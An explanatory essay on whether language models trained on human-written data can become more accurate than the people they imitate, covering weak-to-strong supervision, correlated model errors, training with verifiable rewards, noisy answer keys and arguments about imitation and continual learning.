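Suppose 40% of the old answers and 50% of the new ones are right, independently of each other. Out of 1,000 questions, the new answer corrects a mistake on 300 and introduces one on 200. A supervisor who picks the right answer 70% of the time would accept 210 of the corrections and 60 of the new mistakes. Without the 15% limit, the share of right answers in the data would rise from 40% to 55%.

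Refinement beat preference training in all four settings. Accuracy fell when Ye and colleagues swapped in new answers without asking the supervisor, so the supervisor's choices helped even though they were unreliable.

### Writers short of time

Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with human supervisors. Online workers wrote responses to 1,000 instructions. They had one to two minutes for each and no internet access. In other sessions, workers had 30 to 60 seconds to choose between two responses. The student model had 70 billion parameters.

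In both rounds of refinement, workers preferred the model's response to the original human one, with at least moderate confidence, for more than 20% of the instructions. Each round could replace at most 100 responses. One person had explained "random forest", a machine-learning method, as an unmapped forest in nature, and a worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Refinement again produced a better model than preference training. The preference-trained model improved slowly or levelled off, depending on how tightly its training was limited.

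This is direct evidence that a model can improve on some of the human answers it learned from, but only on answers written in a hurry. A person with more time would probably have avoided many of the mistakes. GPT-4o judged the final models by comparing their responses with reference answers, so the result depends on another model's assessment of quality. Refinement also can't correct a misconception shared by the person choosing between the answers, since that person will prefer the answer that repeats it.

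The results with people most resembled those with unreliable demonstrations and reliable choices. Ye and colleagues suggest that comparing responses to simple instructions is fairly easy even under time pressure. Workers chose the model's responses less often in the second round, either because the responses had become harder to judge or because few of the new ones were better.

### When the student should win

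Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact condition for a simple kind of student, which fits a linear model to its supervisor's estimates with unlimited data. They split the supervisor's error into a part that the student's model can reproduce and a part that it can't. Let I and F be the mean squares of these two parts, for inherited and filtered, and let A be the squared error that the student would have with correct labels. Then

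- supervisor's squared error = I + F
- student's squared error = I + A.

The student is therefore more accurate than its supervisor exactly when F is greater than A. For example, a student might estimate a flat's rent from its size and location. If the supervisor overprices central flats, the student can learn to do the same, so this error belongs to I. If the supervisor's errors depend on the colour of the front door, which has nothing to do with size or location, the student can't reproduce them, so they belong to F. With I = 3, F = 7 and A = 1, the supervisor's squared error is 10 and the student's is 4.

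If the student can fit the truth perfectly, A is zero and the student's advantage is exactly F. F is then also the mean squared disagreement between student and supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes a more general form of this result, from 2024, in which the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus their disagreement. Disagreement isn't always a good sign, because a student too simple to fit the truth would also disagree with its supervisor a lot.

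More accurate supervisors don't always produce better students. Li and Cai construct two cases where the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. They also describe two possible truths that fit the same supervisors' answers and trained students. Under one truth, the first supervisor's student improves on it by 3, and under the other the student is worse by 1. Even unlimited unlabelled data can't show which truth holds, so someone has to supply at least a few correct labels.

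The theory is harder to apply to a large network, which can reproduce almost any pattern of mistakes if it trains for long enough. Weak-to-strong generalization then depends on something else, such as a limited amount of data, to stop the network from learning the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) shows that such a limit can be enough even when teacher and student are the same kind of linear model. The limit has to be tight enough to stop the student from learning the teacher's errors but loose enough for it to learn the true pattern. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) adds that many theories in this area don't guarantee that practical training methods will achieve the predicted gain.

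### Getting the student to use its own knowledge

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about training directly on weak labels. They treat a strong model as a mixture of many possible ways of answering, or concepts, one of which is the one that developers want. The supervisor demonstrates the right concept but makes mistakes. Let η measure how strongly training keeps the student close to its original state. If the supervisor's mistakes are systematic, the student's expected squared error is at least

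[1/(1 + η)]² × (supervisor's squared bias) + [η/(1 + η)]² × (student's original squared bias).

The full bound has a third term, which is never negative. When η is small, the student inherits the supervisor's bias, and when η is large, it keeps its own. If both squared biases are 1, setting η to 1 lowers the bound to 0.5, so an intermediate η may give a lower error than either model. But no setting brings the error to zero, however many weak labels the student is trained on. If the supervisor's mistakes are purely random, the bias disappears and the student only needs more data.

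Somerstep and colleagues propose using the weak labels as examples in a prompt. The strong model infers from several of them what kind of answer the developers want, and answers the remaining questions itself. The developers then fine-tune on these answers.

In one demonstration, the small model Falcon-7B answered questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne. After seeing other pirate answers from Falcon-7B, GPT-3.5 kept the style but correctly named Paul Newman. But when GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned directly on Falcon-7B's answers and then asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it talked like a pirate and gave no rhymes, though the original GPT-3.5 could list several.

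This method relies on the strong model already being able to give the right answers. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) similarly assumes that pretraining has taught the strong model which features matter for the task, and that the weak labels only get it to use them. In the experiments with language models, much of that knowledge probably came from text written by people who knew more than the small supervisor did. If so, the strong model beats its supervisor partly by copying those people, and its success doesn't show that it could surpass them.

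Choosing which weak labels to train on may close much of the remaining gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that in several earlier studies, students with weak supervisors did worse than models trained on correct labels. It proposes learning which of the supervisor's labels to trust, and describes the result as "near-lossless", meaning the student loses little by having a weak supervisor. It also warns that confidently wrong labels can stop a student from learning properly when the questions differ from those the supervisor learned on.

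### Models that make the same mistakes

A student can correct its supervisor only where the two would otherwise disagree. If both already make the same mistake, neither the confidence loss nor a prompt full of examples will fix it. Several studies suggest that language models often share mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that pairs of more accurate models do so more often. In an extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve, even after accounting for the agreement that comes from both being accurate. Harder questions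 explained little of this trend.

Two models can give the same wrong answer without being unusually alike, because one wrong option may be a common mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often two models give the same wrong answer with the rate expected from other models' mistakes on the same question. This helps find models that are unusually alike, but a misconception that every model shares becomes part of the baseline.

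Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training barely changed this figure. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula given earlier for averaging correlated errors, the average of three such models is only as accurate as that of about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more such models could never raise that number above 1.3. For a human crowd, the limit would be between about 3 and 10.

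Small models have the same problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them on rough estimates of unknown quantities. The models tended to overestimate the same quantities and underestimate the same others. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Mistakes in the answer key weren't the main cause of the shared errors.

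### Do small models make human mistakes?

The experiments with small supervisors apply to human supervision only if people's mistakes affect a student model in a similar way. The studies of correlated errors can't show whether they do, because they mainly compare models with each other. Models learn from similar text, so they may pick up the same human misconceptions, but they may also share mistakes that people rarely make.

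Burns and colleagues expected human mistakes to be easier for a future model to copy than a weaker model's mistakes. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, including their errors, but rarely requires it to predict how a much smaller model would label a science question. TruthfulQA suggests that models learn popular misconceptions from their training text. A student with human supervisors could therefore perform more like the student in the experiment where the question contained the supervisor's answer, which recovered almost none of the gap.

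Other differences seem to favor human supervision. If the forecasting correlations are typical, a group of people makes more varied mistakes than a single small model, so a student can filter out more of them. People can also check a fact or think again, and the workers in the refinement experiment seemed better at choosing between answers than at writing them.

The most direct test would use human supervisors who know much less than the student, on questions with known answers. The two-minute limit per response restricted the workers' time rather than their knowledge. Burns and colleagues suggest having children of about eight or nine label data for the strongest models.

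## Signals that do not come from human answers

When two possible truths would lead people to give the same answers, a model needs other information to tell which is real. Rodriguez Dominguez's error floor applies only if everything a model learns about the truth comes from people, and Rodriguez Dominguez also describes what another signal must supply to lower it. Let Y be the truth, S all the human signals and Z the added signal. Then

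I(Y; S, Z) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; Z | S),

where I is again mutual information. The last term is what Z reveals about the truth that the human signals don't. It is zero if Z only repeats what people have already said. If it is greater than zero, the floor can't rise and will usually fall. If Z removes all the uncertainty that the human signals leave, the floor disappears.

In the earlier example where the more popular of two answers is right in 80% of cases, the missing information is 0.72 bits per question. A perfect test would supply all of it. A test that gives the wrong result 10% of the time supplies 0.36 bits, and following its result instead of the popular answer cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%.

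A test that is wrong 25% of the time still provides 0.12 bits of information, but the error rate stays at 20%. Even when the test favours the less popular answer, the popular one is right 57% of the time, so it is best to ignore the test. The result is about a lower bound on error, which can fall while the error itself stays the same. Two independent tests of this quality would cut the error rate to about 14%.

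The paper's experiments add little to this. In one, a language model wrote a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems. A score standing in for human judgement picked the correct solution 69.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 86.8% when a check against the answer key made up a quarter of the score, and to 98.3% when it made up half. The check was almost bound to raise accuracy, because the same key decided which solutions counted as correct.

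In a similar test on computer programs, a score for human style was right 48.1% of the time and the programs' own tests were right every time. An equal mix of the two was also right only 48.1% of the time, which Rodriguez Dominguez attributes to how the experiment rescaled the scores before mixing them. A system can therefore lose the benefit of a perfect signal by combining it badly with others.

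### Ratings from people who couldn't write the answer

People can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Cunningham calls the knowledge behind such judgements tacit, because people use it without conscious access to it. For example, people are better at recognising a word they saw earlier than at recalling it. A model that learns to predict how people judge answers can search for the one they would rate most highly, which people can't easily do themselves.

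In the running example, suppose a rater shown a right answer and a wrong one picks the right one 90% of the time. If a faithful copy writes two answers and the rater chooses between them, the result is right with probability

0.6² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.79.

It is right 92% of the time with four answers in a knockout. Developers who train on ratings usually fit a second model to them, then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

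Cunningham gives the example of a text-summarising project by Stiennon and colleagues, in which raters preferred the summaries of a model trained on human ratings to summaries written by people 70% of the time. Cunningham warns that the comparison may be unfair, because the raters had explicit criteria that the people who wrote the summaries may not have been trying to meet. In later work by Lee and colleagues, raters preferred the model's summaries 80% of the time when it was trained on human ratings and 79% when it was trained on another model's ratings.

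These results measure what people prefer, which can differ from what is accurate. Raters also share misconceptions. On the misconception question, where 60% of writers answer B and 30% correctly answer A, training on ratings would make B more common if most raters prefer it to A.

A vote picks the answer that most people write, while ratings favour the answer that most people prefer after seeing the alternatives. Suppose most people write B, but the correct answer is A. If a good explanation of A changes most people's minds, ratings will correct an error that a vote would keep. If the explanation is too technical for the raters to follow, the ratings may not correct the error.

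### Training on answers that a computer can check

For some tasks, a computer can check an answer without asking anyone's opinion. It can run a program on test cases, verify each step of a formal proof, or apply the rules of a game to see who won. Training on the results of such checks has the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One common version, as Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe it, works like this:

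1. The model writes several different answers to the same problem, often 8 or 16.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
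5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

This can correct a misconception that most writers share. In the misconception question, a faithful copy gives the right answer 30% of the time, so eight attempts will usually include it. Each round makes the right answer more likely, until the model gives it nearly every time. Voting on the same model's answers would have produced B.

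The model has to find the right answer occasionally. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight attempts are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time.

AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, started from random play and became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. It copied no human games, so the accuracy cap did not apply to it.

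In mathematics, the signal can be partly human. Unless the model writes formal proofs, the checker usually compares its final answer with a key that people wrote. But a carefully checked key can correct an error no matter how many careless writers make it, and the model still has to work out how to reach the answer.

### Does this add ability or only make good answers more common?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current training of this kind teaches a model almost nothing new. They compare models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

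An invented test with two problems shows how training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256.

| | Chance of solving problem 1 | Chance of solving problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k increased. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

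With so many attempts, a model might get some answers right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. The original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Lucky answers are even less likely in programming, where a program has to pass every test.

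Yue and colleagues also found that the original model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions on the two problems they examined. By contrast, a model trained to copy a stronger model's solutions did better than the original at every k they tested. They conclude that copying a stronger teacher can add new ways of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they studied only makes existing ones more common.

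Even if they are right, a model that already gives the right answer 30% of the time can become more accurate than its writers without any new ability, as long as it is trained with a signal that picks out the right answer. Pass@256 is also a generous measure of what the original model can do, because a user with 256 answers and no checker wouldn't know which one to believe.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, dispute the conclusion but not the measurements. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, they estimate its chance of success at 1/8, which makes its chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of answers the model tries and may make it stop solving other problems.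 Most of the training goes to problems like this, so a fall in average pass@256 can hide gains on harder ones.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems 20 times. Between the fifth round and the last, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they instead trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above that of the original model. Even with ordinary training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number.

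A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of success per attempt, it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. Some of the apparently new abilities may therefore be rare ones that became more common.

Cai and colleagues report a larger gain. Their method sorts problems by how many attempts a model needs to solve them, shows the model a few worked solutions to problems near the limit of its ability, then applies reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A teacher supplied the worked solutions, for about 20 problems in each of three rounds, so the result doesn't show that checking answers was enough by itself. It fits Yue and colleagues' finding that a teacher can add something new.

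Part of the disagreement is over what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build new abilities by getting better at the small steps in a long problem. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the long one 12% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, so the training only made existing behaviour more likely, but in practice it can now solve a problem it couldn't before.

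Studies of models' internal workings haven't settled the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds 13 internal features linked to reasoning that had no measurable effect early in training but a clear effect by the end, and takes them as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes a model's answers but not how it represents arithmetic errors. These findings are compatible, since a model could gain a few new features while its representation of arithmetic errors stays the same.

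The answer may also vary with the model and the training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, notes that test problems may have leaked into the training data, which would make gains hard to interpret. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes theoretical work suggesting that reinforcement learning often needs a starting model that can already produce the right kind of answer. If so, imitation still matters because it supplies the attempts that the checker chooses between.

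### When the checker is wrong

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that automatic checkers make: false positives, where a wrong answer earns a reward, and false negatives, where a right answer doesn't. If these mistakes are random, training can tolerate many of them. For example, if a checker rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, right answers still earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so training on enough attempts should favour the right ones.

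Mistakes in an answer key are systematic. If the key lists a wrong answer, the model is rewarded for that answer every time and never for the right one, so more attempts at the same problem only reinforce the mistake. Program tests that miss a bug have a similar effect, because they accept the faulty program every time.

Some researchers have claimed that models learn well even when the answer key is wrong. According to Zhu and Kang, Shao and colleagues found that a model trained on entirely incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of those supposedly incorrect answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise the same answer in a different format.

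A more thorough check removed 16.4% of the data. After retraining on the rest, the model's accuracy was 8.5–10% lower than with correct answers, depending on the test. This was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its final answer in a box. Using random numbers as the answer key made the model worse than before training.

Smaller amounts of error did less damage. When 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5%. Zhu and Kang also tried several algorithms designed to cope with noisy rewards, but none did much better than the basic method when half the answers were wrong.

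A test of real human mistakes used a dataset that pairs questions in English with the database queries that should answer them. A hand check of 600 pairs found 372 that needed correcting. Models trained on the original pairs were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. The checker that determined the rewards applied its rule correctly, but people had written the queries it used as a standard, so their errors still affected the rewards.

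Zhu and Kang's results are also relevant to the dispute over new abilities. They report that training on correct answers increased the number of problems their model could solve in several attempts, while training on wrong answers reduced it. Poor data might therefore explain some of the losses in other studies, although the studies also differ in other ways.

### Agreement among a model's own answers

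A model can also learn from whether its own answers fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that labels a set of examples without any human labels. It searches for the labels with the highest value of

α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. For example, if two solutions to the same mathematics problem give different answers, labelling both as correct is a contradiction. Without the second part, the method could score well by giving every example the same label.

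The search starts with a few random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, resolves any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves. Finally, the developers fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

The method worked about as well as training on correct labels in three tests: judging mathematics solutions, TruthfulQA, and comparing chatbot responses. Models trained this way guessed an author's gender from a piece of writing with about 80% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. In a larger test, the researchers used the method to train a chatbot without human labels, and it won 60% of comparisons against one trained with human supervision. The judge was another model, which had probably learned its standards partly from people, so this result is better evidence about preferences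 than about accuracy.

The method works because a model may have learned things that it doesn't normally use in its answers. If its training data contains both a misconception and the evidence against it, the evidence may fit better with everything else the model has learned. The labels that fit together best could then be the true ones, even if the misconception is more common. The TruthfulQA result seems to support this, though true answers in that test share surface features, such as negations, which would also make their labels easier to predict from one another.

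But if a model makes an error consistently, correcting it would make the labels fit together less well. Suppose the model treats an outdated theory as true and has learned to explain every related fact in the theory's terms. Labels based on the theory will then predict one another perfectly. The method also can't find a standard that the model would not otherwise apply, such as one person's unusual taste in poems.

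The data-processing inequality implies that the outputs of a model trained only on human text can't contain more information about the truth than that text does. They can make existing information easier to use, as self-consistency voting does, but they can't settle a question the text leaves open. Rodriguez Dominguez similarly says that signals from a model can reduce noise but leave shared distortions in place.

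Several other methods reward a model for agreeing with itself. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) cites some that use majority votes, the model's confidence or its own judgement of its answers. Zhu and Kang's experiment shows what can happen when the model's usual answer is wrong. The incorrect answers in their answer key came from the same model that they trained. Rewards were on average 149% higher than with a correct key, because the model easily reproduced its own mistakes, and its answers became less varied. This was a worst case, because the researchers kept only questions where the model's answer was wrong.

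### Records of events in ordinary text

The doctors' case notes described earlier contain information that did not come from human opinion. Weather logs, election results and lists of measurements do too, so Rodriguez Dominguez's floor doesn't fully apply to a model trained on such text.

Suppose a thousand people write that a remedy works, and ten clinical trials report that it doesn't. As with Cunningham's question about Venus, a model's answer should depend on the prompt. It will usually say that the remedy works if the prompt resembles an online forum post, but predict a negative result if the prompt is the start of an eleventh trial report. Cunningham suggests asking a model to predict many observations that nobody has made, so that researchers could map a pattern that the model has learned but no scientist has described.

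Records also have shared errors. A badly calibrated instrument shifts every measurement in the same direction, and people may be more likely to publish a trial that succeeded than one that failed. A model that predicts published results accurately would then overestimate how well treatments work. People also decide what to measure, so records may contain nothing about a possibility that nobody took seriously.

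### Can imitation keep learning?

A model could be more accurate than the people it copies and still be unable to gain knowledge the way they did. Byrnes (2026) argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that this is a basic limit of imitation. People invented language, mathematics and science without anyone to copy, and a person who spends 20 years in a new career learns new ways of thinking as well as more facts. Byrnes calls this "real" continual learning and compares it to how AlphaZero improved over a million games against itself.

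Byrnes's main example is a network that learns to play an Atari video game by trial and error, changing its weights over a million steps. Suppose a language model is trained on the whole process to predict the network's moves, and its developers then freeze its weights, as they normally do before people use a model. The model may then play as well as the network did at any stage covered in training. But to keep improving as the network would, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes while its own weights stay fixed. He thinks this is practically impossible. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could do it by finding the network's learning rule, but real models can't search through all possible learning rules.

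Byrnes thinks a model trained to copy people can imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because its training text covers both. He doesn't think it can imitate the process of learning well enough to spend years building a field that isn't in its training data.

Silver and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data can't contain discoveries people have yet to make, and that AI systems will need to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

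One objection to Byrnes's essay was that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning at once. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a model is trained on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then given several textbooks on the subject. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication. But each time it produces a token, it has to make sense of the textbooks and its own notes from the beginning, in a fixed number of processing steps. He predicts that it would fail however many notes it wrote, while a person would gradually learn the concepts and then find the notes easy to read.

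The reader answered that a model might learn to write explanations suited to its own early processing steps, so that it could pick up each new concept quickly. Reinforcement learning could encourage this. Nobody in the discussion had run the linear algebra experiment, so both positions are predictions.

Another objection was that the argument is about transformers rather than imitation. A transformer's layers limit how many steps of learning it can carry out in a single pass, however it was trained. By copying, a network that carries a changing internal state from one step to the next might be able to learn how to learn. This seems right in principle, and Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could do it, but his claim is about the methods developers can use in practice.

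One reader offered an experiment from *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* as a counterexample. A model copied the learning history of a game-playing agent and then improved faster than the agent had. Byrnes objected that the model had probably seen the agent's later, better play. Someone who watches a friend take an hour to beat a difficult opponent may then do it in five minutes, but they have learned the friend's strategy rather than how to discover one. The reader conceded that the chart they had cited didn't settle this. As a clearer test, Byrnes suggested ending the training data well before the agent reaches its best play and seeing whether the model keeps improving past that point.

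Developers can also let a model's weights change. One reader pointed to work by the company Sakana on networks that convert a document directly into an update to a language model's weights. Another noted that each new version of a chatbot learns from what happened with the last one. Byrnes accepts that some such system might work. The disagreement is mostly about what to call it, since the continued learning would come from the program that updates the weights and not from imitation.

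Even if Byrnes is right, a model could still be more accurate than the humans it copies. His argument is about how far a model can go beyond the ideas in its training text, not how accurately it answers questions that people have already answered. A model that removes the random errors of the people who wrote its training text is more accurate than they are, without learning anything after training ends.

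Results from the strongest current systems don't settle either question, because those systems combine imitation with reinforcement learning and often with tools that check their work. When a reader cited a successful mathematics system as evidence that models could teach themselves new ideas, Byrnes pointed out that it relied on Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. A high score on a difficult mathematics test reflects the whole combination. To test imitation alone, researchers would need to compare such a system with a model trained on the same human text but without reinforcement learning or a checker.
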